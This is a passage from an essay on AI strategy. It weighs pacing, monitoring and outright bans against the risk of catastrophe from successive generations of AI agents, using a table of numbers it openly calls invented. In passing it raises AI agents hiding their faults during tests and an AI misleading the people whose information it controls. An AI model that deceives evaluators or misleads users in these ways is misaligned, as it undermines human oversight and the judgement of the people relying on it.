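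The main weakness of changing the order is that nothing prevents the wrong technology from coming first. Amodei says AI has already begun to help improve itself across the industry, and companies have strong reasons to continue. Better forecasting and decision tools tend to need general models, so spending on them may also speed up agents. If one new model improves both collective reasoning and automated research, funders have little control over which of the two advances first. The tools could also do harm, because an AI system that decides what information people see might mislead them just when they most need good judgement.

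### How much is experience with agents worth?

People who eventually want to build a superintelligence have to weigh what they would learn from stronger agents against the harm those agents might do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superintelligence built without further experience of agents has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. People could build four generations of stronger agents first. Each generation would teach them something that reduced the final risk, but might itself cause a catastrophe. The table shows the total risk.

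| What people learn from each generation | Each generation has a 2% chance of catastrophe | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to cut the remaining final risk by a quarter | 19% | 43% |
| Enough to cut it by a twentieth | 38% | 56% |

Experience is clearly worth having only in the top left case, where the agents are fairly safe and people learn a lot from them. If agents hide their faults during tests, as Yudkowsky fears, people will learn much less, and the bottom row is more realistic. Pacing should give people longer to study each generation and so learn more from it. Better monitoring and secure software should make each generation less dangerous. The two approaches therefore work well together, and both would be more useful if an outside regulator could stop a generation that turned out worse than expected.

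If these measures fail and each new generation of agents carries a 10 per cent risk, a complete stop is better than pacing, even for someone who expects people to build superintelligence one day. If a ban could hold for ever, it would also avoid the 40 per cent risk.
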